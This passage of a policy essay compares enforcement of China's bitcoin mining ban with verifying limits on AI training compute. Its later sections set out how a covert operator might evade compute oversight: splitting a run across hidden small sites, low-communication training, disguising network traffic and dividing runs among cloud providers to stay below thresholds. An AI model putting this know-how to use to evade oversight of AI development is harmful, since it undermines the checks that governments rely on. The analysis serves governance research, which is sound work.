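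Cheap electricity is the most likely attraction. Xinjiang's wind and solar capacity grew by an average of 20.8% a year between 2014 and 2023, a more than fivefold increase, according to an article published by the National Bureau of Statistics of China in August 2026. Xinjiang is far from China's big coastal cities, and a wind farm earns nothing from electricity that the power lines cannot carry away. A nearby mine can buy that electricity at a price that suits both sides.

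Data centres may have given miners somewhere to put their machines. Xinjiang's planning commission and the regional branch of State Grid support building data centres, and the region hopes to attract AI training and other work from the east. A data centre has the power connection and cooling that a mine needs, so an owner short of customers has a reason to rent space to miners. The number of owners who have done so is unknown. In the long run, support for data centres could drive miners out, since AI companies can pay more for the power.

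The trade press also reports that officials tolerated some mining. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* inferred from recent activity that mining in remote parts of Xinjiang had been tolerated as long as operators kept a low profile. Hashrate Index calls some Chinese mining "semi-tolerated". Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, attributed the surviving mines to favouritism towards people close to the Communist Party. These writers know the industry well, but none of them names an official who gave permission or describes a specific arrangement.

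### What rig sales can show

Rig makers' accounts offer another check on the revival, since growth on this scale requires machines. Canaan, a Nasdaq-listed rig maker, reported that in 2025 it sold machines with a combined 36.5 EH/s worldwide, 14.6 of that in the last quarter and so 21.9 in the first nine months (Canaan, 2026). Philpot's figures imply that China's hash rate grew by about 35 EH/s over the same nine months, from roughly 110 to 145. Even if every machine Canaan sold in that period had gone to China, more than a third of the growth would have had to come from other makers' machines or used rigs.

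Canaan's sales in China cannot have been large in the fourth quarter. North America accounted for $125 million of the company's $165 million in product revenue, which leaves at most $40 million for China and all other markets combined. Canaan's total revenue is a poor measure of demand for rigs because it includes income from the company's own bitcoin mining. In the second quarter of 2025, that mining provided $28.1 million of the $100.2 million in revenue that Canaan (2025) reported.

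Sales also depend on the price of bitcoin. Canaan sold only 2.5 EH/s in the second quarter of 2026 and blamed the weak bitcoin price, poor mining returns and seasonal limits on power (Canaan, 2026). A fall in Chinese orders that year would therefore be weak evidence about enforcement.

Even a confirmed sale to a Chinese customer does not prove that the rig ran in China. Meta-Luban, a large Chinese company that repairs and sells rigs, told Forkast in 2022 that about 80% of its clients were Chinese but that they mostly wanted to move their machines to North America, Central Asia and Africa. Its workshops in Sichuan and Shenzhen handled about 20,000 rigs a month, most of them bound for other countries. Conversely, manufacturers' accounts do not include miners' purchases of used rigs from brokers. Sales figures are also not a fully independent check on Hashrate Index's estimate for China, because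 Hashrate Index uses data on rig trading to calculate it.

### The December 2025 inspections

Jack Kong, a former co-chair of Canaan who now runs the chip company Nano Labs, wrote on X on 13 December 2025 that mines in Xinjiang were facing renewed scrutiny. Two days later he wrote that the network's hash rate had fallen by 100 EH/s, or 8%, since the day before, and that at least 400,000 machines had been shut down.

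Kong had not counted any machines. His post, which ForkLog reproduced, shows that he divided the fall in the world's hash rate by an assumed average for each rig:

100 EH/s ÷ 250 trillion guesses per second = 400,000 rigs.

The calculation is correct only if every machine that stopped was in China. A one-day change of 8% is also weak evidence that any machines stopped, because a daily estimate based on block counts can vary that much by chance.

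Hash rate did fall that Monday. Mining pools, which measure the work their members submit, recorded the drop too. But the steepest falls were at pools that mainly serve North America. TheEnergyMag found that Foundry lost about 180 EH/s within hours, and that Foundry and Luxor together lost about 200 EH/s. A cold snap had hit the United States that weekend, and miners there often switch off when power is scarce. The large pools with Chinese origins lost about 100 EH/s combined, which matches Kong's figure, but they have members around the world, including in Russia and the United States.

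| Measure | Reported fall |
|---|---|
| World total, one day (Kong) | 100 EH/s, or 8% |
| World total, seven-day average since 12 December (Harper) | 63 EH/s, or 5.6% |
| Foundry and Luxor, 15 December (TheEnergyMag) | about 200 EH/s |
| Pools of Chinese origin, 15 December (TheEnergyMag) | about 100 EH/s |
| Major pools combined, still missing on 17 December (TheEnergyMag) | about 20 EH/s |

Most of the lost hash rate had returned by 17 December. The next day, Foundry and Luxor were above their earlier levels, and only SpiderPool, a pool with Chinese origins, was still down substantially, by about 20 EH/s. TheEnergyMag took this as the more realistic sign of closures in Xinjiang, though a large customer moving from SpiderPool to another pool would produce the same drop. Litecoin, another mined currency, lost about 20% of its hash rate that Monday and had recovered little by the time of the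 report. Enforcement may have affected its miners more than bitcoin's.

#### Support for the larger figure

Harper spoke to several people in the industry who supported Kong's account. One anonymous source said that about 100 EH/s was going offline for an extended inspection that the central government had started. Kevin Zhang, by then at another company, said that as many as 500,000 machines might be affected, which together with their supporting equipment used 2 gigawatts (GW).

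Harper's estimate of 1.3 to 1.63 GW is not independent support, because it relies on Kong's count of 400,000 to 500,000 machines. Dividing the estimate by that count gives about 3.25 kilowatts per machine at both ends of the range, which is the rating of the Antminer S19, the model Harper used as a baseline. But Harper did not use the machine speed from which Kong had calculated the count. An S19 makes about 100 trillion guesses a second, so 400,000 of them would produce only 40 EH/s.

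The strongest argument that a large shutdown took place is that it could have been brief. Harper's source said that many miners had switched off voluntarily after the authorities began investigating operators who promoted their sites on social media. TheEnergyMag also considered it plausible that some miners had shut down for the weekend and quietly returned when the scrutiny eased. If so, the recovery in the pool data would hide a real shutdown. CNBC's sources had described miners doing the same in 2021, for weeks instead of days.

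A lasting loss of 100 EH/s is much less likely. It would have removed more than two-thirds of the 145 EH/s that Hashrate Index had estimated for China in October, but the January estimate was still 125 EH/s. The evidence best fits a brief shutdown of some tens of EH/s, with about 20 EH/s staying off for longer. At Kong's figure of 250 trillion guesses a second per machine, 20 EH/s would be 80,000 machines.

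Other writers kept repeating the larger numbers. On 22 December the investment company VanEck (2025) reported the loss of 1.3 GW and nearly 400,000 machines, and suggested, without giving evidence, that the power was probably going to AI instead. Philpot's January update repeated the 400,000 figure alongside a fall of only 20 EH/s for China. Kong had reached 400,000 by assuming that each rig was five times as fast as those two figures together imply, so the low implied speed is not evidence that Xinjiang's rigs were old or slow.

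Low earnings were also pushing miners to switch off before Kong posted anything. Bloomberg's *Crypto Rout Squeezes Bitcoin Miners as AI Pivot Gains Urgency* (2025) reported on 10 December that mining income per unit of hash rate had recently hit a record low. According to VanEck, the owner of an Antminer S19 XP, a 2022 model, could break even paying up to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour for power in December 2024, but only 7.7 cents a year later.

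### Undetected or tolerated?

Mining could have returned to Xinjiang because officials could not detect it, or because they knew about it and let it continue. If they could not detect it, stricter orders from Beijing would achieve little without better detection methods. But if they already knew where the mines were, an order might close them within days, as happened in Sichuan in 2021.

The size of the industry suggests that it was tolerated. The 20 EH/s that probably stayed off in December would have used 0.3 to 0.5 GW, depending on the age of the rigs, so miners must have been using at least that much power beforehand. The companies supplying it could hardly have missed this, but Beijing may not have known. A local official or power company may tolerate a mine and conceal it from the central government, as Xiao Yi did in Fuzhou. In that case Beijing would not have detected the mine, and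 the failure would be one of state capacity, because local authorities were not carrying out the central government's ban.

The social media posts fit either explanation. Operators who advertised an illegal mine presumably expected local officials to tolerate it. But if the posts prompted the inspections, as Harper's source and TheEnergyMag both suggest, the central authorities either had not known about these mines or had ignored them until the publicity became embarrassing.

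A state may also mine under its own ban. Venezuela reaffirmed a total prohibition in May 2026, but its estimated hash rate rose from 5 to 6 EH/s that quarter. A researcher quoted by Philpot said the government ran the great majority of the country's mining. Nothing comparable has come to light in Xinjiang, and the state entities that Zhejiang caught in 2021 were mining on a tiny scale. Still, Venezuela shows that a high hash rate under a ban does not by itself mean the authorities have lost control.

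Records that would settle the matter for Xinjiang must exist, but most of them are in the files of power companies and inspectors.

| Evidence | If officials could not see the mines | If officials tolerated them |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity accounts | The mines appear as other businesses, or have a private supply | The supplier's files identify them as mines |
| Start of an inspection | Inspectors search for sites or follow up tips | Inspectors arrive with a list of known sites |
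| After an inspection | Miners move to new, smaller sites | The same sites reopen |
| Disciplinary cases | Officials were deceived or careless | Officials protected mines or took payments |
| A sustained order from Beijing | Mining declines slowly as inspectors find sites | Mining falls within days and stays down |

Philpot's comments on 2026 bear on the third row. In the second-quarter update, he wrote that Chinese operators had responded to enforcement by relocating instead of leaving the business, which would suggest that they were running hidden mines. But he inferred this from the growth in China's hash rate over the previous year, and the hash rate would also have grown if the old sites had reopened. Satellite images could help distinguish relocation from reopening, because they could show the rows of cooling fans and the substation that a large mine needs, and heat from a building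 would show whether the machines inside were running again after the inspectors left.

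## How AI computing differs from bitcoin mining as a target for inspectors

Satellite images have helped outsiders measure a large AI site in Inner Mongolia, one of the four provinces that held most of China's bitcoin mines. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in the research group's data centre directory, estimates that the computing equipment there can draw 170 megawatts (MW). The group based this on pictures of the site, its cooling equipment, company statements and data on Huawei's chips. A bitcoin mine of that size could split into fifty smaller ones and earn as much as before. For an inspector, the most important difference between the two is whether AI computing could do the same.

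### Why mining splits easily and training does not

Each guess in bitcoin mining is independent of the others. A rig receives a short description of the next block from its pool, makes its guesses, and reports back several times a minute in messages of perhaps a hundred bytes. At that rate a 10 MW mine with about 3,000 rigs sends less than one megabit per second, a small part of a household broadband connection. If the owner spread the rigs over 300 sheds, they would make just as many guesses.

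Frontier AI training, which produces the most capable models, works differently from bitcoin mining. A model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them in small steps. At each step, each chip receives part of a batch of text and calculates from it how the parameters should change. The chips then average their results and apply the same change to every copy of the model before starting the next batch. They may do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

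A large model also does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide it among many chips that must stay synchronized. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, notes that the usual method therefore assumes fast links, identical chips and a stable pool of machines under one operator. Even then, faults are common. Meta's training run for its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days.

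Links inside a data centre can carry more than 400 gigabits per second, while links between separate sites usually carry less than 10, according to *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). Developers therefore have good reason to put all their chips in one place.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues built on this in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an early case for governing AI through its hardware. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) summarises their argument that governments can govern AI through large training sites because these are easy to detect and have few owners. Later papers have examined how small a site can be before this stops being true.

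### What an AI site looks like from outside

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit for detection from above at about 10 MW, the load of roughly 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of AI computing power. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with this much cooling equipment looks unusual from above. The cooling equipment at a 1 MW site resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and a 100 kW site fits in a 12-metre container.

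The 10 MW figure comes from a single test of an image classifier. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range. No one had tried to disguise these buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a determined operator might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult.

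Electricity records are no better for telling an AI site from a mine. Both draw a steady load day and night, as do cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. An operator can also avoid the grid, as some Sichuan miners did by buying power from small dams. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, which is within the range of the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers.

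*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could combine such evidence with infrared images, visits to suspect sites, social media posts, and the records of companies that supply data centres with specialised parts other than chips. Chinese officials could demand supplier records and enter suspect buildings without foreign help, so they could find more at home than the limits of satellites imply.

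#### Cost, owners and supply

An AI site also costs far more than a mine that draws the same power. In a note to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a mining company estimates that one exahash per second of capacity costs $30 million, including buildings. At the efficiency the company assumes, that capacity draws 15 MW, so the cost is $2 million per megawatt. Huawei's site cost an estimated $6.4 billion, or about $38 million per megawatt. Miners could also move their rigs by truck, and many did so twice a year. George and colleagues therefore think AI data centres may be less mobile than mines, but add that cloud companies can send customers' work to another country without moving any equipment.

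Most AI chips belong to a small number of companies. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the buildings housing only 15% of the total. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, and a government that knows who owns the chips can ask the owners where the rest are. Smuggled chips are harder to trace because they may not appear in any sales record.

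The supply of new AI chips is easier to track than the supply of bitcoin rigs was. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Bitcoin rigs also came mostly from a few makers, but China had roughly two million of them by 2021, assuming its mines drew 6.4 gigawatts and each rig used about 3 kilowatts. Huawei's output is still small because Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026. Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 in 2028, which would give Chinese officials many more domestic chips to track.

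| | Bitcoin mining | Frontier AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest useful unit | One rig, about 3 kilowatts | 10,000 or more linked chips, about 10 MW |
| Power of large sites | Up to 500 MW in the United States | About 1,000 MW |
| Cooling | Usually fans | Chillers or cooling towers |
| Links | Under 1 megabit per second for a 10 MW mine | Over 400 gigabits per second inside a site |
| Cost per megawatt | About $2 million | About $38 million at Huawei's site |
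| Owners | Many, from companies to individuals | A few large companies |
| Other uses of the hardware | Almost none | Most kinds of AI work |

Legal mines can be large too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 American mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Miners choose large sites because they are cheap to run, but a ban can drive miners into much smaller ones, where each rig still makes as many guesses.

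### Breaking up a frontier site

The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle in the United States. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the capacity of its computing equipment at about 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, and a site need not devote all its chips to one training run. Suppose, though, that a developer wanted to use this much power for a single run and hide it in pieces:

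number of hidden sites = 1,037 MW ÷ power of each site.

| Power of each site | Comparable to | Sites needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | A large underground mine in China | 52 |
| 10 MW | The smallest AI site that satellites reliably show | 104 |
| 1 MW | A data centre with a hospital's cooling equipment | 1,037 |
| 100 kilowatts | A container with about 100 H100s | 10,370 |
| 2.4 kilowatts | The average mining address found in Jiangsu | 432,000 |

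China's experience suggests that people evading limits on AI computing could find enough electricity. Mines operating there despite the ban, whether officials had missed them or tolerated them, probably drew 3 or 4 gigawatts in October 2025, as much as three or four data centers the size of the one in New Carlisle. But the mines needed to exchange almost no data, unlike sites training an AI model together.

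How much data the AI sites would have to exchange depends on the model. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a run ten times as large, with 10 gigawatts of power and a model of 72 trillion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, a tenth of the computing power suits a model and a body of text that are each smaller by the square root of ten. That gives about 23 trillion parameters. Scaled down in the same way, a 100-day run would make about a million updates, or one every 8.5 seconds. At 16 bits per parameter,

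data per update = 23 trillion × 16 bits ≈ 370 terabits, or 46 terabytes.

If the sites form a ring and pass their results around it, each link carries roughly this amount in each direction, however many sites there are. Keeping up with the chips would take

370 terabits ÷ 8.5 seconds ≈ 43 terabits per second

on every link. That is about a fifth of the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, and a ring of 104 sites has 104 links. Over a business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second, a single update would take about ten hours and the whole run more than a thousand years.

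A container of a hundred H100s would have about 8 terabytes of memory, too little to hold even one copy of the model. The developer would have to split the model itself across several containers, which would then have to exchange intermediate results during each training step as well as updates at the end of it.

A large company could solve the network problem by laying its own cables. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design connects 23 sites with 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre for about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. This would help a company that cannot get enough power in one place, but even the smallest site draws 300 MW, which is too much to hide. Operators of hidden sites in China would have to rent the network capacity from state-owned telecoms companies or dig trenches for their own cables. With ordinary training methods, a frontier site is therefore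 much easier to find than the same load spread over small mines.

### Training over ordinary links

Researchers have found ways to train models with much less communication, which considerably weakens the example's conclusion. In DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. In its developers' tests, quality fell only slightly with up to 500 steps between exchanges. Other methods round the changes to fewer bits or send only the largest changes.

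Exchanging changes every 500 steps, at 4 bits per parameter instead of 16, would cut the traffic in the example by a factor of 2,000:

43 terabits per second ÷ (500 × 4) ≈ 22 gigabits per second.

That is only about twice the capacity of the business connection. Each site would have to pass on roughly 11.5 terabytes every 71 minutes. This is a lot of traffic for a supposed warehouse, but it may not stand out at an ordinary data centre. If the methods work together at this scale, slow links would no longer confine the run to one site. In its 2025 article, Epoch AI expected enough of these methods to work for much larger runs, but noted that developers had not tested many of them at scale or in combination.

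Unlike splitting up a bitcoin mine, the methods also waste computing power, and the waste grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight lowers the model's quality as much as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extends this trend to 10,000 sites and gets a factor of 6. The same extrapolation gives about 2.5 for the 104 hidden sites, so the run would take 250 days instead of 100. To finish in 100 days, the developer would need about 320 sites and 3.2 gigawatts, since each added site increases the waste slightly.

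#### How far the experiments have got

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B* what they call the largest run of this kind over the internet. Up to 20 participants at a time, most with eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained a model of 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They alternated 20 minutes of computing with an average of 70 seconds of exchanging heavily compressed changes to the model, which kept their chips busy about 94.5% of the time. An earlier internet run, INTELLECT-1, kept its chips busy about 82% of the time with a model a seventh of the size.

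The compression figures imply that each participant downloaded about 37 gigabytes per exchange, which would take ten minutes at the stated limit of 500 megabits per second. The reported time was 70 seconds, so the limit probably applied separately to each of a participant's eight chips, making the download about eight times faster. The result is still impressive, but the connections were probably faster than the paper seems to suggest.

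Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text in an ordinary data centre. It did worse on some other tests. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and Covenant-72B's training run used only about 160 chips at a time. Those chips would have drawn roughly half a megawatt, too little for the satellite test to detect even if they had all been in one room. The experiment therefore shows that training can work over slow links, but not that anyone can coordinate a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

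*DiLoCoX* (2025) reported training a model of 107 billion parameters over a network of only 1 gigabit per second. Google researchers are developing DiLoCo further, for example in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Large companies have lawful reasons to do this work, such as reusing older chips and protecting better against faults, so the methods will probably improve even if no one wants to evade a limit on compute.

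In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest AI training runs conducted over the internet used a thousandth of the computing behind the leading models. Their computing was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the leading models, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubted that this would happen, because volunteers and small companies are unlikely to gather enough chips. It used bitcoin as one guide to how far such networks could grow, valuing bitcoin's worldwide equipment at about $30 billion, roughly the price of a one-gigawatt AI site.

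That doubt applies less to a rich company or a government department than to volunteers. But a covert operator would also have trouble buying the chips. Matching New Carlisle would take about 380,000 of Nvidia's GB200-generation chips, assuming the chip density in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips, spread over many countries and buyers, have no traceable owner.

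Inspectors might also look for signs of distributed training in internet traffic. Barnett (2026) suggests in *The Closing Window* that internet providers could search for its typical patterns, though skilled operators might disguise them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites INTELLECT-1, which exchanged data only about once every 38 minutes, as an example of how a run can hide its signature. The same paper warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier runs physically. Covenant-72B's participants coordinated through a public blockchain and a commercial storage service. Investigators could start with these services, as they could with a mining pool, but an operator who owned every site would not need them.

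### Smaller runs and finished models

A developer may not need a thousand megawatts for long. Better methods keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year according to the estimates Barnett cites. Fitting the New Carlisle run into a single 10 MW site would require about a 100-fold reduction. That would take a little over four years at 3-fold a year, or just over one year at 60-fold. More efficient chips would shorten these times.

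The newest AI models need ever larger sites. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Repeating what the leaders did a few years earlier, however, takes less computing power over time. So inspectors may find it easier each year to spot whoever is training the most capable model, and harder to spot those repeating earlier work, who matter just as much if the aim is to prevent a particular dangerous ability. Bitcoin miners don't see a similar drop in the computing power they need, because the network raises the difficulty as rigs improve.

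The lower the limit on AI training, the smaller the sites that inspectors must find. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals to prohibit training runs above a set number of arithmetic operations, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 30% of that. A site with 10,000 H100s, which satellites can barely detect, would reach 10²⁴ operations in four days and 10²⁷ in more than ten years. The proposal with the lowest limit would also require monitoring of any group of more than about 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s use around 20 kilowatts, about as much as six bitcoin rigs, so enforcing that rule would mean finding sites as small as those that Chinese officials often missed.

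#### Running a trained model

Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Eight H100s draw about 10 kilowatts, as much as three bitcoin rigs. Copies of a model can also work on separate tasks without exchanging data, so running models can be split across sites almost as easily as mining. A government trying to stop people from using an existing model would therefore have to search for small sites, as China did with underground miners. The search might be harder, since a single copy might be enough to do the harm.

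This matters for training, too, because developers increasingly have models practise on problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. Separate machines can generate the attempts and send back only the results. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 run that used more than 800 machines in this way, generating attempts took four times as much computing as updating the model. A developer could therefore split much of such a run into small, hidden pieces and keep only the rest together. Barnett also fears that a model able to do AI research could speed up the search for better methods without any large training run.

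### Finding, identifying and stopping

An inspector has to find a site, work out what it is computing, and stop it if the work is forbidden. China's mining ban tested finding and stopping sites on a very large scale, but rarely tested working out what they were computing. Once mining was illegal, a running bitcoin rig was itself evidence of a breach, because the machine does almost nothing but mine.

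AI chips give no such evidence, because the same chip can train a forbidden model one day and answer customers' questions the next. A limit on frontier training would normally still allow small training runs and the use of approved models. Gansu's monitoring rules could reveal mining through constant heavy use, but such use is normal at any busy AI site. A developer could also divide a training run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a permitted amount. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to splitting bank deposits to stay below the threshold for anti-money-laundering reports.

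The mining campaign met a simpler form of this problem. Lin Qingxing's mine in Fuzhou passed for a supercomputing centre for years, and many of the state bodies that Zhejiang investigated had malware rather than miners. In both cases officials could find out by inspecting the machines or their software. For AI, Koopmanschap and Barten list stronger measures, such as resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use and network traffic, and repeating part of a declared computation to check the result. Barnett cautions that operators might find ways around such monitoring, and that states that don't trust it could switch the chips off instead.

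The same versatility gives owners a reason to comply. After the ban a bitcoin rig had no lawful use in China, but the owner of an AI data centre could switch to permitted work and keep most of the income. George and colleagues see versatility as a drawback. The economists estimate that switching GPUs from Ethereum to similar currencies undid about 30% of the energy saving, and they point out that AI hardware is versatile too. They are concerned with carbon emissions, which any use of the chips adds to. A limit on training, however, can let owners move chips to lawful uses, provided that inspectors can tell when an owner switches back.

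A large AI site would be at least as easy to shut down as a bitcoin mine, because its chips are in one place and a power company can disconnect them as quickly as Sichuan's disconnected the mine in Heishui. But the work may survive, because developers save copies of an unfinished model so that they can resume after a fault, and another site with enough chips could resume from the same copy. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett, so a finished model fits on a portable disk, and he doubts that a government could ever prove it had deleted every copy. Confiscating a bitcoin rig leaves no comparable work to resume, because its failed guesses are useless to other miners.

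## Whether Beijing would enforce limits on AI as it did on mining

Sichuan's officials knew where the registered mines were for weeks before closing them, and acted only when Beijing left them little choice. A limit on AI computing would also depend on whether China's leaders wanted it enough to overrule the people who profit from the industry. The leaders' reasons for closing the mines, and what they gave up by doing so, suggest how determined they had to be.

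### Why Beijing closed the mines

The first reason officials gave was financial risk. The State Council committee's statement of 21 May 2021 promised to "resolutely prevent the transfer of individual risks to the society", in the translation quoted by Slashdot's *China Will Likely Ban All Bitcoin Mining Soon*. Vice-premier Liu He called the crackdown necessary to prevent "illegal securities activities", according to Fortune (2021). Ma places the crackdown in a long series of campaigns against speculation in garlic, tea, peer-to-peer loans and other goods, and says officials feared that such speculation would end in riots by ruined investors. This motive is the best documented, because the body that began the national campaign stated it. But it explains the ban on trading better than the ban on mining, since Chinese investors can speculate just as easily on coins mined in Texas. An industry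 figure quoted by Forkast linked financial risk to mining more directly, suggesting that businesses the financial system relied on had become tied to mining, so mining losses could spread.

Mining also offered a way to move money out of China. Miners pay for electricity in yuan and receive coins they can sell abroad for dollars, outside the country's currency controls. Hu (2025), in *Paradoxical Infrastructuring*, a study of Chinese policy on blockchain and AI, names capital flight and monetary sovereignty among the concerns that blockchain raised. Estecahandy notes that Beijing was tightening its control of electronic payments at the same time, and Ma sees a connection with the central bank's own digital currency. The central bank cited the growth of cryptocurrencies as a reason for developing the digital yuan in a white paper, but that was in July 2021, when most large mines had already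 closed. The evidence for these motives is mostly based on timing.

Energy targets clearly mattered in Inner Mongolia. Fortune (2021) reported in early May that it was the only region to exceed its energy quota, among those given targets by Beijing in 2019, and that its leaders had been reprimanded. The regional government blamed bitcoin mines, although it planned to add twice as much coal power in 2021 as in the year before. Carbon is a weaker explanation for the national campaign, which also closed mines running on hydropower. Feng and Borak described in the South China Morning Post how Sichuan's miners went from model energy consumers to pariahs within a year. Ma attributes this to cuts in coal power, which had left the country short of electricity of every kind. That explanation fits the autumn of 2021 better than June, when Sichuan's rivers were high and the province had power to spare.

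The most specific motive reported for the ban, fatal coal mine accidents, is also the hardest to check. A person who had attended high-level government meetings told Bloomberg that cryptocurrency mining had raised demand for coal, and that some producers had reopened idle coal mines without permission, causing more fatal accidents. Fortune's *What helped spur China's crypto crackdown?* (2021), which carried the story, also cited a preliminary investigation into an accident that trapped 21 people in a Xinjiang coal mine that April. Someone with knowledge of the inquiry said the mine had restarted illegally to help meet demand from cryptocurrency farms. Neither source was named, and the ministries did not respond.

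A rough calculation suggests the effect could only have been local. If bitcoin mines in the coal provinces drew 3.4 gigawatts, and a power station burns about 0.4 kilograms of coal per kilowatt-hour, they needed some 12 million tonnes of coal a year. That is about 0.3% of the roughly 4 billion tonnes China mines annually. In one district of Xinjiang, though, bitcoin's share of coal demand could have been large enough to make an idle pit worth reopening.

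The motives for the ban probably varied by place. Energy targets explain why Inner Mongolia acted two months before the national campaign, and financial risk helps explain why mines in Sichuan were closed even though they used clean power. Financial regulators, energy planners and possibly safety officials had separate reasons to dislike mining, and its main defenders were local governments and small power companies.

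### What the ban cost

Mining was worth little to the Chinese economy. At the time the network paid out 900 new bitcoins a day, of which Chinese miners earned about 46%. On 26 May 2021 a bitcoin sold for $39,293, so their gross income was running at

900 × 0.46 × 365 × $39,293 ≈ $5.9 billion a year.

This $5.9 billion is about 0.03% of China's output that year, before subtracting the cost of machines and electricity. Bitcoin's price later rose, but the number of new coins per block halved in 2024, China's share was already falling before the ban, and underground miners kept part of the income. The $5.9 billion is also roughly the most that miners could have moved abroad in new coins each year. That is small compared with foreign-exchange reserves of more than $3 trillion, so capital flight is unlikely to have been the main motive for closing the mines.

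Few people probably lost their jobs, since a mining hall needs only a small staff. Power companies in the mining provinces lost steady customers but sent more electricity to the rest of China. Small hydropower plants with poor grid connections must have done worse. Local governments lost tax revenue, but many had taxed the mines lightly, and findings by Benetton and colleagues suggest other local businesses may have benefited.

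Cryptocurrency exchanges also withdrew in September 2021. Huobi stopped registering mainland customers, and another large exchange, with 25% to 30% of its users in China, paused new registrations there, Forkast reported. These losses resulted from the trading notice, however, and fell largely on companies that had already moved their legal domicile abroad. Chinese rig makers kept selling to foreign miners, who wanted more machines because of the ban.

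Emiliano Pagnotta, a finance professor quoted by Singapore Management University, calls the ban a "strategic blunder". Whoever controls more than half of bitcoin's hash rate can add blocks faster than everyone else combined, and so can shut out payments or reverse recent ones. Pagnotta argues that a government hostile to bitcoin had more leverage while it could threaten to do this than after a ban that lowered the hash rate only temporarily.

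Pagnotta's argument uses China's 2019 share of 75%. By April 2021, China no longer had a majority on the Cambridge map, and Beijing would first have had to take control of the machines from their private owners. It could also have pressured the big pools of Chinese origin, but their members can switch pools in minutes. Pagnotta was not sure that Beijing regrets the ban. If his argument is right, China lost an option that it had shown no sign of wanting to use.

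### What China has at stake in AI

A single AI site, such as Huawei's in Inner Mongolia, can cost more than all of China's bitcoin miners together earned in a year, and the leadership wants more such sites. *China's AI Policies*, a comparison with American policy, describes how the state directs spending on infrastructure and research and channels investment through state-owned companies. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 aims to expand the domestic supply of AI infrastructure and spread the use of AI through the economy.

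The central government also chose to put data centres in some of the regions that once attracted miners. Xi Jinping announced in 2022 that China would build them in the poor but energy-rich west, CoinGeek reported. Data centres bring local governments far larger investments than the mines that were once disguised as data centres, and they have Beijing's approval. To close AI sites, Beijing would often have to rely on the same officials who had competed to attract them.

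Data centres strain the power supply too, but Beijing has treated them differently from mines. Sixth Tone reported that in April 2021 Beijing's city government told data centres involved in bitcoin mining to report their electricity use, and that an official complained that the growth of data centres in general was making it harder to control emissions and meet peak demand. The mines had to close. Xiong's *Cooling the Machine* describes how the state instead regulated data centres, with binding efficiency standards and requirements to use green electricity. Concern about energy, which helped turn Beijing against mining, is therefore unlikely to turn it against AI.

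Rivalry with the United States gives AI a military and strategic value that mining never had. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that China had retreated from stricter AI safety proposals amid arguments that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security, and that American lawmakers had backed away from regulation for similar reasons. Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. That gives Beijing a strong reason to refuse a limit that would keep it behind. Beijing may also suspect the motive behind any such proposal. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that Washington has so far used controls on computing hardware to hold back its adversaries, above all China.

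#### Talks with Washington

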